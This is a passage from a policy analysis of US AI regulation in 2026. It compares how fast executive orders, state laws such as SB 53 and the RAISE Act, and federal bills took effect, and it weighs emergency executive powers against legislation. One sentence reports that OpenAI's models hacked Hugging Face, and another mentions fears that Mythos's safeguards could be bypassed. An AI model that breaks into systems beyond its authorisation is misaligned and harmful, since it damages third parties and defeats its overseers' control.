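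| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 0, with no public proposal | The administration or OpenAI | Either can end a voluntary arrangement |
| June 2026 order | 13 | President | A new order |
| December 2025 order on state laws | About 22 | President | A new order |
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | 295 | Congress | A new statute |
| California's SB 53 | 359 | State legislature or Congress | Repeal or federal override |
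| New York's RAISE Act | 667, if it starts on schedule | State legislature or Congress | Repeal or federal override |
| Great American AI Act | 184 so far, not introduced | Its sponsors | They can abandon it without a vote |

Some of these figures understate how long the faster measures took. The June order took 13 days, but the framework it called for took another two months. SB 53 would have taken 694 days if the count began with SB 1047. Still, the quickest statute in the table took more than 20 times as long as the June order.

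### What fast action gains and costs

In June 2026 no statute allowed a regulator to stop the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 was in force but did not let California block a model. If officials were right that someone could get around Mythos's safeguards, only the executive branch could respond within days. That speed also made mistakes more likely. Lutnick's letter set no standard that Anthropic could meet, affected users everywhere, and came after the models were on sale.

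An order can also test an idea before Congress writes it into law, as Trump's 2019 order on AI research did. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order contains the basic structure of a workable system but does not make it mandatory. Congress could build on the classified tests and the 30-day window, but it would need to know how they work, which models they cover and what the tests have found. Keeping the framework secret makes it far less useful as a trial.

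Executive action may instead relieve the pressure to legislate. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that companies could share new models with CAISI before release without any new law, which gives Congress a reason to do nothing. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, expected the opposite, because unilateral White House decisions might be the kind of crisis that moves Congress. Both views have some support. The alarm over Mythos helped bring Trahan into the negotiations, but six months later no frontier AI bill had become law. The election and the dispute over state laws would explain much of that delay even if the White House had done nothing.

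A slow legislative process gives opponents time to weaken a statute, so waiting for one does not guarantee a better result. California dropped shutdown requirements and audits, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. If Congress copied those compromises and overrode the states, they would become the national rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models hacked Hugging Face. California's legislature can do so within a year, but under a federal override, any change would need to go through Congress. An expiry date on the override would limit this danger, provided that Congress does not keep extending it.

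Congress could limit executive action while keeping its speed. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court first, which protects companies better but takes longer in an emergency. A law could let the government restrict a model for a few days on its own authority, then require a judge's approval to continue. Lutnick's controls lasted 18 days, so such a limit would have forced the government to defend its evidence in court or let the models return sooner.
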